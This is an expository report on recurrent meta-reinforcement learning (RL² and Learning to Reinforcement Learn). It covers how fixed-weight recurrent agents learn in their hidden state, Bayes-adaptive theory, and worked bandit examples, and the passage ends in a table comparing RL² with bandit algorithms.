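# Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning and the learning algorithms that form in hidden state

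## How a recurrent agent learns while its weights stay fixed

Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning trains a neural network to learn new tasks from little experience, with no further change to its weights. The training is ordinary reinforcement learning, run slowly across many related tasks. After training, the network adapts to each new task through its memory alone. Two groups published the method in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) introduced the lasting short name in *RL²* (read "RL squared"), while Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) called it deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. Both groups held that the trained network contains its own learning algorithm, which nobody wrote and which can differ from the algorithm that trained it. Much of the later research is about what that inner algorithm is, how close it comes to the best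 possible use of evidence, and whether it counts as an optimizer.

### Reinforcement learning when the task is unknown

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. It is not told which action would have been right. Its policy is the rule that turns its situation into an action, usually by assigning a probability to each available action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

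The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, a horizon that limits episode length, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so an agent that sees the state and has already mastered the MDP needs no memory. Many environments show the agent only part of the state, such as the view from where it stands in a maze. The model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and knowing what happened earlier helps the agent choose its next action.

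The simplest RL problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms. Each arm pays out with its own unknown probability, and nothing else in the environment changes. The hard part is dividing a limited number of pulls between exploration (trying arms to find out what they pay) and exploitation (pulling the arm that has looked best so far). Performance is usually measured by regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. If the best arm pays μ* on average and the arm aₜ pulled at step t pays μ(aₜ) on average, the regret over T steps is the sum of μ* − μ(aₜ).

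Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) replaces the single task with a task distribution, which is a family of tasks that each have some probability of coming up. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game whose tracks differ in slipperiness. The agent can use the same steering and braking skills on every track, so it only has to discover how much grip each one has. For bandits, the family might be all two-armed machines with payout probabilities between 0 and 1.

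An agent that faces a family of tasks does not see which task it is in, even if it sees every state perfectly. Duan and colleagues point out that a distribution over fully observable MDPs is therefore itself a POMDP, in which the MDP's identity is hidden. They trace the idea to the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum, who in 1960 described controllers that must control both a system and their own estimate of it at the same time. Feldbaum observed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, can solve such problems in principle but is usually impractical. RL² instead trains a network with memory on the problem and relies on training to find a solution.

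### Weights and activations

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training sets. They are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from a particular input to an output, and in a plain feedforward network they are gone by the next input. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself. Writing θ for the weights, xₜ for the input at step t and hₜ for the hidden state (the activations that carry over), the network computes

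hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁; θ)

and derives the action probabilities from hₜ. The hidden state can thus depend on everything since the start of the sequence, although θ never moves.

Training such a network over long sequences is hard because the error signal has to travel backwards through every step and tends to vanish or explode. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduce this problem. An LSTM has memory cells that preserve a stored value by feeding it back into themselves unchanged, and learned gates that control when new information enters and when the stored value is released. A GRU works similarly with fewer parts.

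### The training procedure

The RL² procedure, as Duan and colleagues set it out, runs as follows.

1. Draw a task from the task distribution and set the hidden state to its starting value. Training requires only the ability to draw tasks, not a formula for the distribution.
2. Let the agent act in that task for a fixed number of episodes, n. At each step the network receives the current state or observation, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a termination flag that is 1 if the last action ended an episode and 0 otherwise. At the very first step there is no last action or reward, so placeholder values fill those slots.
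3. From this input and the old hidden state, the network computes a new hidden state and a probability for each action. A random draw from those probabilities picks the action.
4. When an episode ends, return the environment to a start state but keep the hidden state.
5. After n episodes the trial is over. Discard the hidden state, draw another task and begin again.
6. Adjust the weights with a standard RL algorithm so as to raise the expected discounted reward summed over the whole trial.
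7. After many rounds of this, freeze the weights and test the agent on newly drawn tasks.

The network outputs only probabilities, and the action is sampled outside it, so without the last action as an input it would have no record of which arm it had pulled. Without the termination flag, a reset to the starting position could look like an ordinary result of the last move. The reward is the most important of these inputs. When Wang and colleagues withheld it from the network on their bandit tasks and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance.

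That result is easy to misread because the reward was still reaching the agent's training algorithm. During training, the reward goes both to the RL algorithm that changes the weights (the outer loop) and into the network as an input that changes the hidden state (the inner loop). The outer loop is slow and pools experience from all the tasks, while the inner loop starts afresh in each trial and uses only experience from that trial. Freezing the weights stops the outer loop but not the inner loop, so any improvement a frozen agent makes during a trial has to come from its hidden state.

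Some kinds of meta-RL change the weights in the inner loop. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), the best-known alternative, the outer loop searches for good starting weights, and the agent adapts to each task by taking a few steps of gradient descent from them. MAML's designers chose this inner learning rule, whereas RL²'s designers specify none. Whatever inner rule exists in RL² forms in the weights through training on reward.

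### Why the trial-long objective rewards early exploration

The sum in step 6 is where the pressure to learn quickly comes from. If M is a task drawn from the distribution ρ, the outer loop maximises

E over M from ρ of E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where t runs over every step of the trial instead of stopping at the end of an episode. Discounting aside, this is the same as minimising regret over the trial. An action that earns little now can raise the total if it reveals something that pays later.

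Wang and colleagues isolated the effect with an eleven-armed bandit in which each trial lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1, and the position of the good arm changes at random between trials. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and this reward identifies the good arm, so 0.2 means arm 2. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average and any other arm gives 1.4, so an agent trained to maximise the reward from a single pull would never choose the eleventh. But over five pulls, ignoring discounting, pulling the eleventh arm once and then the good arm four times gives 20.55 on average, while trying the first ten arms in turn until one gives 5, and then staying with it, gives 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and the good arm from then on.

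The outer loop trains the network to do this. Both groups used policy-gradient methods, which make an action more probable when the rewards that follow it are higher than expected. These rewards are counted to the end of the trial, so the first pull gets credit for rewards from the next four. The training signal also passes backwards through the hidden states, so it reaches the weights that control what is stored after the first pull and the weights that use the stored value later. The same training therefore produces both exploration and the storage that makes it useful.

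When a trial spans several episodes, an agent with fixed weights can learn from one episode to the next only if its hidden state carries over. Duan and colleagues placed an agent in a randomly generated maze for two episodes, with the target in the same place each time. A good agent searches efficiently in the first episode and goes straight to the target in the second. Their agents mostly did this, although some occasionally lost track of the target and searched again. If the hidden state had been reset after the first episode, or if the credit for each action had stopped there, training would not have rewarded the agent for remembering where the target was.

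### A frozen agent on two arms

Wang and colleagues' simplest bandit has two arms with independent payout probabilities, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A trial is 100 pulls. They trained an LSTM with 48 hidden units on 20,000 trials, then set the learning rate to zero and ran it on 300 new ones. The table shows an invented but typical opening to one of those test trials. Its last column gives the payout probabilities that a learner would estimate for the two arms after each pull if it started with no preference and only counted wins and losses.

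| Pull | Last action and reward fed in | Hidden state | Arm pulled | Payout | Estimates for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | placeholders | h₁ | A | 1 | 2/3, 1/2 |
| 2 | A, 1 | h₂ | A | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | A, 0 | h₃ | B | 1 | 1/2, 2/3 |
| 4 | B, 1 | h₄ | B | 1 | 1/2, 3/4 |
| 5 | B, 1 | h₅ | B | 0 | 1/2, 3/5 |

The weights are identical in all five rows, while the input, hidden state and resulting action probabilities change. At the third pull, the estimates for A and B are equal, but A has been pulled twice and B never. Pulling B therefore gives more information, and 97 pulls remain afterwards to use it. A well-trained agent should lean towards B here, using a tendency to explore that is stored in its weights and a record in its hidden state that B is untried.

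The hidden state returns to its starting value at the start of the next trial. If arm A now fails on the first pull, the same frozen network will tend to switch to B on the second, whereas in the earlier trial it stayed with A. The network keeps no information about the earlier machine, but its weights still hold the general strategy for machines of this kind, which they held before the trial began. Resetting the hidden state after pull 50 would have a similar effect, and the agent would have to start learning again with 50 pulls left. However, Wang and colleagues' bandit agents also received the current step number as input, so they would still have information about how far into the trial they were.

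The estimates in the last column come from the counting learner. The procedure does not require any of the 48 hidden numbers to be a count or a probability, so theory and experiments on trained networks are needed to find out what they hold. There is a theoretical reason to expect them to approximate Bayesian beliefs about the task, because the trial-long objective averages over the task distribution.

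### The two papers of November 2016

The designs differ in their parts and hardly at all in principle.

| | Duan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GRU, 256 units | LSTM, 48 units in the bandit experiments |
| Outer-loop algorithm | Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) | Advantage actor-critic |
| Inputs besides the observation | last action, last reward, termination flag | last action, last reward, and in most experiments the step number |
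| Memory reset | on entering a new task | on entering a new task |
| Name for the whole stay in one task | trial | episode |
| Name for one pull of a bandit arm | episode | trial |
| Main task families | bandits with unrelated arms, random small MDPs, mazes | bandits with related arms, tasks adapted from psychology and neuroscience |

TRPO limits how much each update can change the policy. Advantage actor-critic gives the network a second output, an estimate of the reward still to come, and updates the policy according to how far the actual reward exceeded the estimate. Neither algorithm is essential. Hoppmann and Scholz note that later work got better results from RL² with a newer one, Proximal Policy Optimization. Their survey also follows the approach from recurrent networks to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

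Wang and colleagues use "episode" for what Duan and colleagues call a trial, and the "trials" inside it are single pulls when the task is a bandit. The two methods therefore handle the hidden state the same way, even though Wang and colleagues reset it at the start of every "episode" and Duan and colleagues stress that it persists across episodes. From here on, this report uses Duan and colleagues' terms, except that one pull is a step.

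The two groups differ more substantively in their choice of tasks, as Wang and colleagues point out. Bandits with unrelated arms allow a comparison with algorithms that have mathematical guarantees, and on these bandits both groups' agents came close to the best of those algorithms in many settings. Bandits with related arms show whether the learned algorithm has learned the regularities of its training tasks.

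### Where the idea came from

The idea that a network can learn without changing its weights is much older than recurrent meta-reinforcement learning. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that work by changing weights. They concluded that a system may show learning behaviour with no change in its synapses. As a demonstration, they converted a network trained by backpropagation, the standard method of computing weight changes from errors, into one with fixed weights.

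Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, sketch how to turn the weight of one connection into an activation. An ordinary learning rule computes a new weight from the old weight, the signals on either side of the connection, and the error. A recurrent network can approximate that rule, with the old weight circulating in a loop as a signal. A unit that multiplies its two inputs can then replace the connection by multiplying the incoming signal by the circulating value. The weights of the enlarged network encode the learning rule and do not need to change.

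This construction starts from a known learning rule. The next step towards RL² was to find the rule by training. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) treated a recurrent network with random weights as a learning machine with a very poor algorithm, and improved that algorithm by gradient descent on the weights. They called gradient descent the supervisory algorithm and the recurrent network the subordinate system. Each training sequence came from a different function. At every step the network received a new input and the correct answer for the previous input, and had to predict the answer for the new one. The correct answer came one step late because the network would otherwise have learned to copy it to the output. Training penalised errors at every step, which favoured networks that worked out the function early. The network's state was reset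 after each sequence.

Hochreiter and colleagues tried several recurrent designs, and only the LSTM succeeded. After training, it could approximate any quadratic function of two variables, within the range they used, after about 35 examples. The length of the training sequences affected the result, much as the length of a trial does in RL². On one family of curved functions, networks trained with 64 examples per function needed about 10 examples to learn a new one, while networks trained with 1,000 needed about 50. Hochreiter and colleagues describe the slower algorithms as more exact. Their results support this only in part, because the largest error left after learning fell from 0.07 to 0.05 but the average error on the test sequences was higher.

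Younger and colleagues also examined what the memory cells held, probably the first such inspection of a network trained to learn in this way. On the sixteen Boolean functions of two arguments (AND, OR and so on), four units held a binary code for the current function. On a family of functions with three adjustable parameters, the cells stored three continuous values. In both cases the memory seemed to identify the current task and little else. Younger and colleagues only observed the cells, in small networks, and they thought it very difficult to extract the rules encoded in a recurrent network's weights.

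Duan and Wang and their colleagues changed the feedback. The 2001 network received the correct answer at every step regardless of its output, so its guesses had no effect on what it could learn. An RL² agent receives only the reward for the action it took and gets no feedback on the arm it didn't choose. Its inner algorithm therefore has to choose which evidence to collect as well as interpret it.

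## What theory says the hidden state should contain

An RL² agent chooses which evidence to gather, so it needs a record of what it has learned about the current task. Bayesian decision theory describes the ideal record and the ideal way to act on it. A 2019 argument connects that ideal to what a recurrent network should store after enough training.

### The unknown task as a hidden variable

In the POMDP that a family of tasks forms, the unknown task is the hidden variable. (It belongs to the environment, whereas the hidden state belongs to the network.) The ideal agent works with a belief state b, which gives a probability b(M) to every task M in the family. At the start of a trial, b is simply the task distribution ρ. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

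b′(M) = p(s′, r | s, a, M) · b(M) / Σ_N p(s′, r | s, a, N) · b(N)

The numerator multiplies the old belief in M by the probability that M would have produced what just happened. The denominator adds up the same product over every task N in the family, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The agent's probability of choosing a does not appear because the agent chose without knowing M, so its choice is no evidence about M.

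*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the general belief update for POMDPs, where the hidden part of the state can change between steps. The update first carries the old belief forward through the transition probabilities, then weights it by the likelihood of the new observation. Here the hidden part is the task, which stays the same for the whole trial, so only the weighting is needed.

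For a bandit arm with an unknown payout probability p, the family of tasks is continuous and the belief is a density over p. Suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. A success multiplies the density at each p by p, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − p. After S successes and F failures, the density is proportional to

p^S · (1 − p)^F

which is the Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. Its mean is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2). The estimates in the last column of the earlier table of five pulls come from this formula.

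Any two histories with the same S and F lead to the same density, whatever the order of the successes and failures. The pair (S, F) is therefore a sufficient statistic for this arm, and updating the belief means adding 1 to S or F. Most families of tasks have no summary this simple.

### A decision process whose states include beliefs

The agent can't see the task, but it can compute its belief about what the task is. Adding this belief to the state gives an ordinary MDP in which nothing is hidden, called the Bayes-adaptive MDP. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) traces the framework to work by Martin in 1967, and Duff's dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), is about computing good approximate solutions to it. The Bayes-adaptive MDP differs from the original MDP as follows.

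- Its states are pairs (s, b) of an environment state and a belief. Duff calls them hyperstates.
- When the agent takes action a in (s, b), the next environment state is s′ with probability Σ_M b(M) · T_M(s′ | s, a), where T_M is the transition function of task M. This is the average over tasks, weighted by the current belief.
- Once s′ and the reward are known, the belief moves to b′ by the update rule above, with no further randomness.
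- The reward is the expected reward under the belief.
- The horizon is the whole trial. For n episodes of H steps, it is n × H steps.

Let V_k(s, b) be the most that an agent can expect to earn in the k steps that remain. Then

V_k(s, b) = max over a of E[ r + γ · V_{k−1}(s′, b′) ], with V_0 = 0.

The Bayes-optimal policy takes the maximising action in every pair. The equation contains no bonus for exploring. Information has value only because it can increase later rewards, so it is worth less as k gets smaller.

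Duff describes the search for an optimal learning strategy as "a sort of meta-problem", with optimality defined over the environments the agent is likely to encounter. RL²'s outer loop has the same objective, because the average reward per trial that it maximises is the value of the Bayes-adaptive MDP when the starting belief is ρ. So no policy that depends on the trial's history can score higher on the training objective than the Bayes-optimal policy for ρ. That policy is best on average but can do badly on a particular task. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) point out in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the optimal policy for that task does at least as well. The two are equal when, for example, the prior contains only the true task.

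The equation is usually impossible to solve exactly. Duff notes that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and Zintgraf and colleagues call exact solution "hopelessly intractable for most interesting problems". The designer often doesn't know how to parameterise the possible tasks. Even with a parameterisation, updating the belief may take too much computation, and planning over all future beliefs takes too much even when the exact belief is known. Small bandit problems are an exception, and their solutions show what the ideal agent does.

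### Three pulls, worked by hand

Suppose an agent has three pulls left on a two-armed bandit, with no discounting. It knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.55. The other arm gives 1 with an unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The unknown arm's expected reward is 0.5, so an agent that always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward will pull the known arm three times, for a total of 1.65.

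The Bayes-adaptive calculation works backwards from the last pull. With one pull left, the agent can't use any new information, so it should pull the arm with the higher expected payout. With two left, the value of an arm is its expected payout plus the value of the situation it leads to. The table lists the situations that matter, with values that assume the best possible play afterwards.

| Pulls left | Successes, failures on the unknown arm | Its expected payout | Value of pulling the known arm now | Value of pulling the unknown arm now |
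|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | **0.55** | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | **0.55** | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 3/4 | 0.55 | **0.75** |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1.100 | **1.108** |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1.217 | **1.350** |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1/3 | **1.100** | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1.658 | **1.725** |

Take the fifth row, where the unknown arm has succeeded once and two pulls remain. Pulling it again pays 2/3 on average. With probability 2/3 it succeeds again, its expected payout rises to 3/4, and the agent stays with it. With probability 1/3 it fails, its expected payout falls to 1/2, and the agent switches to the known arm. The total is 2/3 + (2/3)(0.75) + (1/3)(0.55) = 1.35. After a first failure, the agent does best to take the known arm twice, for 1.10. The first pull itself pays 0.5 on average, and success and failure are equally likely, so trying the unknown arm first is worth

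0.5 + ½ · 1.35 + ½ · 1.10 = 1.725.

Trying the unknown arm first lowers the expected payout of that pull by 0.05, but the information gained is worth more than that. With the same belief and only one pull left, the agent should take the known arm. With two left, the unknown arm is still better, by less than 0.01. The right action therefore depends on how much of the trial remains as well as on the agent's belief.

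### What the memory has to keep

In the three-pull problem, the full belief needs S and F for the unknown arm. The agent must track the number of pulls left separately, because pulls of the known arm leave S and F unchanged. When both arms are unknown, the agent needs a pair of counts for each. These four counts add up to the number of pulls so far, so an agent that has learned how long trials last can work out how many are left. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that, in general, success and failure counts for every arm are sufficient for an optimal policy on independent arms of this kind.

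Storing only the counts greatly reduces the number of possibilities the hidden state must distinguish. Before the last pull of a 100-pull trial with two arms, each of the 99 earlier pulls has two possible arms and two possible results, so there are about 4 × 10⁵⁹ possible histories but only 171,700 possible sets of counts.

The same holds for tasks with several states. Guez and colleagues note that if the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities of an MDP, unordered counts of the transitions seen so far can replace the full history. The agent also needs its current state, which it observes.

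These are the statistics for independent arms and transitions. A different task distribution needs different ones, even if the agent's inputs and actions look the same. If two arms' payout probabilities always add up to 1, a failure on arm B is the same evidence as a success on arm A, so two counts are enough where independent arms need four. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, one pull of the eleventh arm reveals which arm is good, and the memory then only has to hold that arm's number. In Duan and colleagues' mazes, the belief is about the layout and the target's position, and counting wins would be useless.

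An agent can also act optimally with less than the full belief. In the three-pull problem, the best policy is to pull the unknown arm until it fails once, then take the known arm. This requires only one bit of memory, which records whether the unknown arm has failed. An agent that stored only this bit could not tell whether the arm's expected payout was 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4. Training on reward alone gives this agent no reason to keep the counts. Some RL algorithms do provide a reason. In advantage actor-critic, the network also outputs an estimate of future reward, which should be 1.35 after one success and 0.75 after two. To get these estimates right, the network has to distinguish the two cases.

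### Three ways to act on the same belief

In the bandit literature, the best-known exact solution is the Gittins index, which the statistician J. C. Gittins published in 1979. It applies when the arms are independent, pulling one arm leaves the beliefs about the others unchanged, and the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards that goes on forever. The index of an arm is the highest ratio that any stopping rule can achieve between the discounted reward from pulling that arm and the discounted number of pulls:

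G = max over stopping rules τ of E[ Σ_{t<τ} γᵗ rₜ ] / E[ Σ_{t<τ} γᵗ ].

Gittins proved that the optimal policy always pulls the arm with the highest index. In the example, the known arm has an index of 0.55 at any discount. For the unknown arm with γ = 0.9, the simple rule "stop after the first failure" already gives a ratio of about 0.68, so its index is at least that high and the agent should start with the unknown arm. The theorem makes the optimal policy easier to compute. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that the number of joint beliefs is exponential in the number of arms, while the index treats each arm separately. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* contrasts the relatively efficient solution for bandits with the intractable general problem of learning an MDP optimally. This is why so many comparisons between trained agents and exact Bayesian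 ones use bandits.

Thompson sampling uses the same beliefs in a simpler way. At each step, the agent draws one task at random from its current belief and takes the action that would be best if that task were the real one. It therefore picks each action with the probability that the action is best. In the example, the unknown arm is better than the known one if its success rate is above 0.55, which has a probability of 0.45 at the start, so a Thompson sampler chooses the unknown arm on the first pull 45% of the time. If it has not tried that arm before the last pull, it still chooses it 45% of the time, even though the information can no longer help later choices.

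| Agent in the three-pull problem | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Knows the unknown arm's success rate | 1.954 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.725 |
| Always takes the known arm | 1.650 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.634 |

Thompson sampling does worse here than a strategy that never explores. Three pulls are too few to show its strength, which is in long runs. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a proof that, for arms that give a reward of 1 or 0 and a uniform prior, its regret grows no faster than the lowest rate any reasonable algorithm can achieve as the number of pulls increases.

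The difference between Bayes-optimal behavior and Thompson sampling is larger in tasks with structure. Zintgraf and colleagues placed an agent in a small grid with a goal in an unknown cell, for six episodes of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the possible cells in an efficient order. Thompson sampling, which they call posterior sampling, picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and picks another if the goal is absent, often crossing cells it has already checked. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent did as well as one that knew the goal from the start. Posterior sampling took six episodes to reach that level.

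Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy for a two-armed bandit can both run on the same four counts. Finding those counts in a trained network's hidden state would not show which of the two policies the network follows, or whether it follows either.

### Why sampled tasks produce Bayesian predictions

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training should lead to Bayesian behaviour even though nothing in the RL² procedure applies Bayes' rule. The argument is easiest to follow for prediction, where a network sees a sequence one symbol at a time and has to give probabilities for the next.

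Let P(θ) be the probability of drawing task θ, and P(τ | θ) the probability that task θ generates the sequence τ. The network assigns its own probability π(τ) to the sequence, which is the product of its predictions along the way. Its loss is −log π(τ), so it pays a high price for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The expected loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) · [ −log π(τ) ].

The term in brackets does not depend on θ, because the network never learns which task it is in. The sum over θ can therefore go inside, and the loss becomes

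−Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ).

This is the cross-entropy between P and π, and it is smallest when π(τ) = P(τ) for every sequence. The best predictor is thus the mixture of all the tasks, weighted by their prior probabilities. Although the weights in this mixture are fixed, its predictions adapt. Conditioning the mixture on the symbols so far gives

P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past),

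in which each task's prediction counts in proportion to its updated probability.

The expected loss sums over too many tasks and sequences to compute exactly, so training estimates it by repeatedly drawing a task from P(θ) and a sequence from that task. The average loss over these draws is called a Monte Carlo estimate. With enough draws, minimising the average is close to minimising the expected loss, and the minimiser is close to the Bayesian mixture.

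A network can learn to make Bayesian predictions by fitting its training data. Suppose the data come from two equally common coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Among training sequences that begin with heads, 90% come from the first coin, which matches the posterior probability given by Bayes' rule. The next toss in those sequences is therefore heads in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A network that fits the data will learn to predict heads with 82% probability after one head, even though nobody told it that there were two coins.

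Ortega and colleagues call this amortisation because the network does the work of inference once, during training, and afterwards needs only a pass through fixed weights. Guez and colleagues had earlier used the same property of samples for planning. Their algorithm draws one task from the current belief, simulates a possible future in it, and averages over many such simulations in a search tree, without updating the belief inside each simulation. With unlimited samples, it converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. Unlike a trained recurrent network, it must repeat this search at every decision.

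Decision-making is harder than prediction because the agent's actions affect what it sees, and the best actions are unknown at the start. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train a network with memory in this setting, which produce different agents. One requires an expert that knows the task. The network acts, and at each step it is trained toward the action the expert would take. By the same reasoning as for sequences, the network does best by matching the expert's actions averaged over the tasks that are still plausible. In the three-pull problem, an expert would pull the unknown arm in the 45% of tasks where it is better, so the network would learn to pull it with probability 0.45, which is Thompson sampling.

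The second way, which RL² uses, trains on reward summed over the whole trial. The network has to improve its policy and average over tasks at the same time, which Ortega and colleagues regard as far more difficult. For RL², the theory predicts the Bayes-optimal policy, including its dependence on the time left in the trial.

### The coin-toss machine

With fixed weights and a fixed starting memory, a recurrent predictor is a state machine, with a set of states, a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the input, and an output for each state. Ortega and colleagues' second claim is that if the predictions are optimal for every past, the memory must be a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything about the past that matters for prediction.

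The diagram below shows the smallest such machine for a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each state is labeled with the counts (heads, tails) and the predicted probability of heads, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). A head moves the machine down and to the left, and a tail moves it down and to the right.

```
tosses
  0                       (0,0) 1/2
  1                 (1,0) 2/3   (0,1) 1/3
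  2           (2,0) 3/4   (1,1) 1/2   (0,2) 1/4
  3     (3,0) 4/5   (2,1) 3/5   (1,2) 2/5   (0,3) 1/5
```

Heads then tails leads to the same state, (1,1), as tails then heads. After ten tosses there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 states. The states (0,0) and (1,1) both predict 1/2, but the machine can't merge them because the next toss changes their predictions by different amounts. One more head raises the prediction to 2/3 from (0,0) but only to 3/5 from (1,1), where the estimate rests on more evidence. The memory therefore has to hold the strength of the evidence as well as the current best guess.

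Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 LSTM cells on this problem, using 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. When they projected its memory states onto the two directions in which they varied most, the result closely resembled the triangular lattice above. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one network on one very simple problem, and the comparison is by eye. Mikulik and colleagues later measured the agreement on fourteen prediction and bandit tasks and found it close.

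### The conditions behind the argument

The argument applies to the exact minimiser of the loss. Whether a real network comes near it depends on several conditions, some of which RL² satisfies by design.

The starting memory plays the role of the prior, so it must be the same in every trial, whatever the task. RL² meets this condition by resetting the hidden state between trials.

The network must also be able to represent the optimal policy and have enough memory for the necessary states. This is easy on the coin problem. On problems without the kind of symmetry that lets different histories lead to the same state, the number of histories the network must tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of the trial. A network that is too small will have to merge some of them, which makes its predictions or actions worse. Mikulik and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody knew how to measure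 the effective capacity of such a network precisely, and they chose their network sizes by trial runs.

Even if the network can represent the optimum, the theory has to assume that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The three-pull problem shows how weak the pressure to explore can be. An agent that always takes the known arm earns 1.65 of a possible 1.725, or 96%, without learning anything within the trial. A high score is therefore weak evidence of Bayes-optimal exploration on tasks where exploration is worth little. Such an agent also produces almost no data about what would have happened after trying the other arm. Ortega and colleagues' training template starts with random actions and gradually makes them less random, so that the network can estimate the value of each option before it commits to one. They add that people usually find a good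 schedule by experiment.

Finally, the test tasks have to come from the training distribution. Over any sequence, the Bayesian mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the true task θ by at most −log P(θ). For a task with a prior probability of one in a thousand, the excess is at most about 10 bits in total, however long the sequence. But there is no such guarantee for a task with zero prior probability. Suppose training used only unknown arms with success rates between 0 and 0.5, next to the same known arm at 0.55. The Bayes-optimal agent for that distribution never tries the unknown arm, since it could not be better than the known one. If the unknown arm's true rate at test is 0.9, the agent loses 0.35 in expected reward on every pull and never discovers this.

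Another weakness of a trained network, compared with an exact Bayesian calculation, is that its rule for updating memory has been fitted only to the inputs and memory states that came up in training. In trials longer than those in training, or after unusual runs of results, its behaviour depends on how well it generalises, and Ortega and colleagues' argument doesn't guarantee that it will generalise well.

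### Sufficient is not the same as minimal

The coin-toss lattice is the smallest machine that predicts optimally, but the training objective does not reward being the smallest. A network could use separate states for heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads, make the same prediction from both, and have exactly the same loss. It could also remember the last three tosses in addition to the counts. Ortega and colleagues say that trained networks often hold more than the minimal statistics, and that training from different random starting weights can produce different machines. According to *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), RL² agents have reached the Bayes-optimal policy with hidden states that deviate from the minimal ones.

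This limits what an experimenter can conclude from finding the belief inside a network. A network that simply stored every pull and result in order would also hold a sufficient statistic. That record determines the counts, so a sufficiently powerful program for reading beliefs out of activations would succeed even if the network never combined the evidence until it chose an action. But the counts don't determine the order of the pulls, so an experimenter who can calculate the counts from the network's states, and the states from the counts, has much better evidence that the network learns by counting.

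## Scores against algorithms with known guarantees

If training brings an RL² agent close to the Bayes-optimal policy, the agent should earn about as much as the best hand-designed algorithms on the same tasks. Both groups tested this first on bandits, because mathematicians have proved how well several bandit algorithms perform. Besides the Gittins index and Thompson sampling, the rivals included upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which have a proven limit on their regret after any finite number of pulls. At step t, the version known as UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest value of

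average payout so far + c · √(2 log t / number of pulls of that arm).

The constant c sets the size of the second term, a bonus that is largest for the arms the algorithm has pulled least. No comparable theorem covers a particular trained network, so its regret has to be measured.

### Bandits with 10 to 500 pulls

Duan and colleagues used 5, 10 or 50 arms and trials of 10, 100 or 500 pulls, with each arm's payout probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In each of the nine settings, they averaged the total reward over 1,000 test problems. The comparison favored the competing algorithms, because Duan and colleagues tuned those algorithms' adjustable constants separately for each setting and gave the Bayesian methods the true distribution of payout probabilities. The exact Gittins index is hard to compute, so they tried several published approximations and kept whichever scored best.

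| Pulls | Arms | Gittins | Thompson | Optimistic Thompson | UCB1 | Greedy | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 84.3 | 78.0 | 84.9 |
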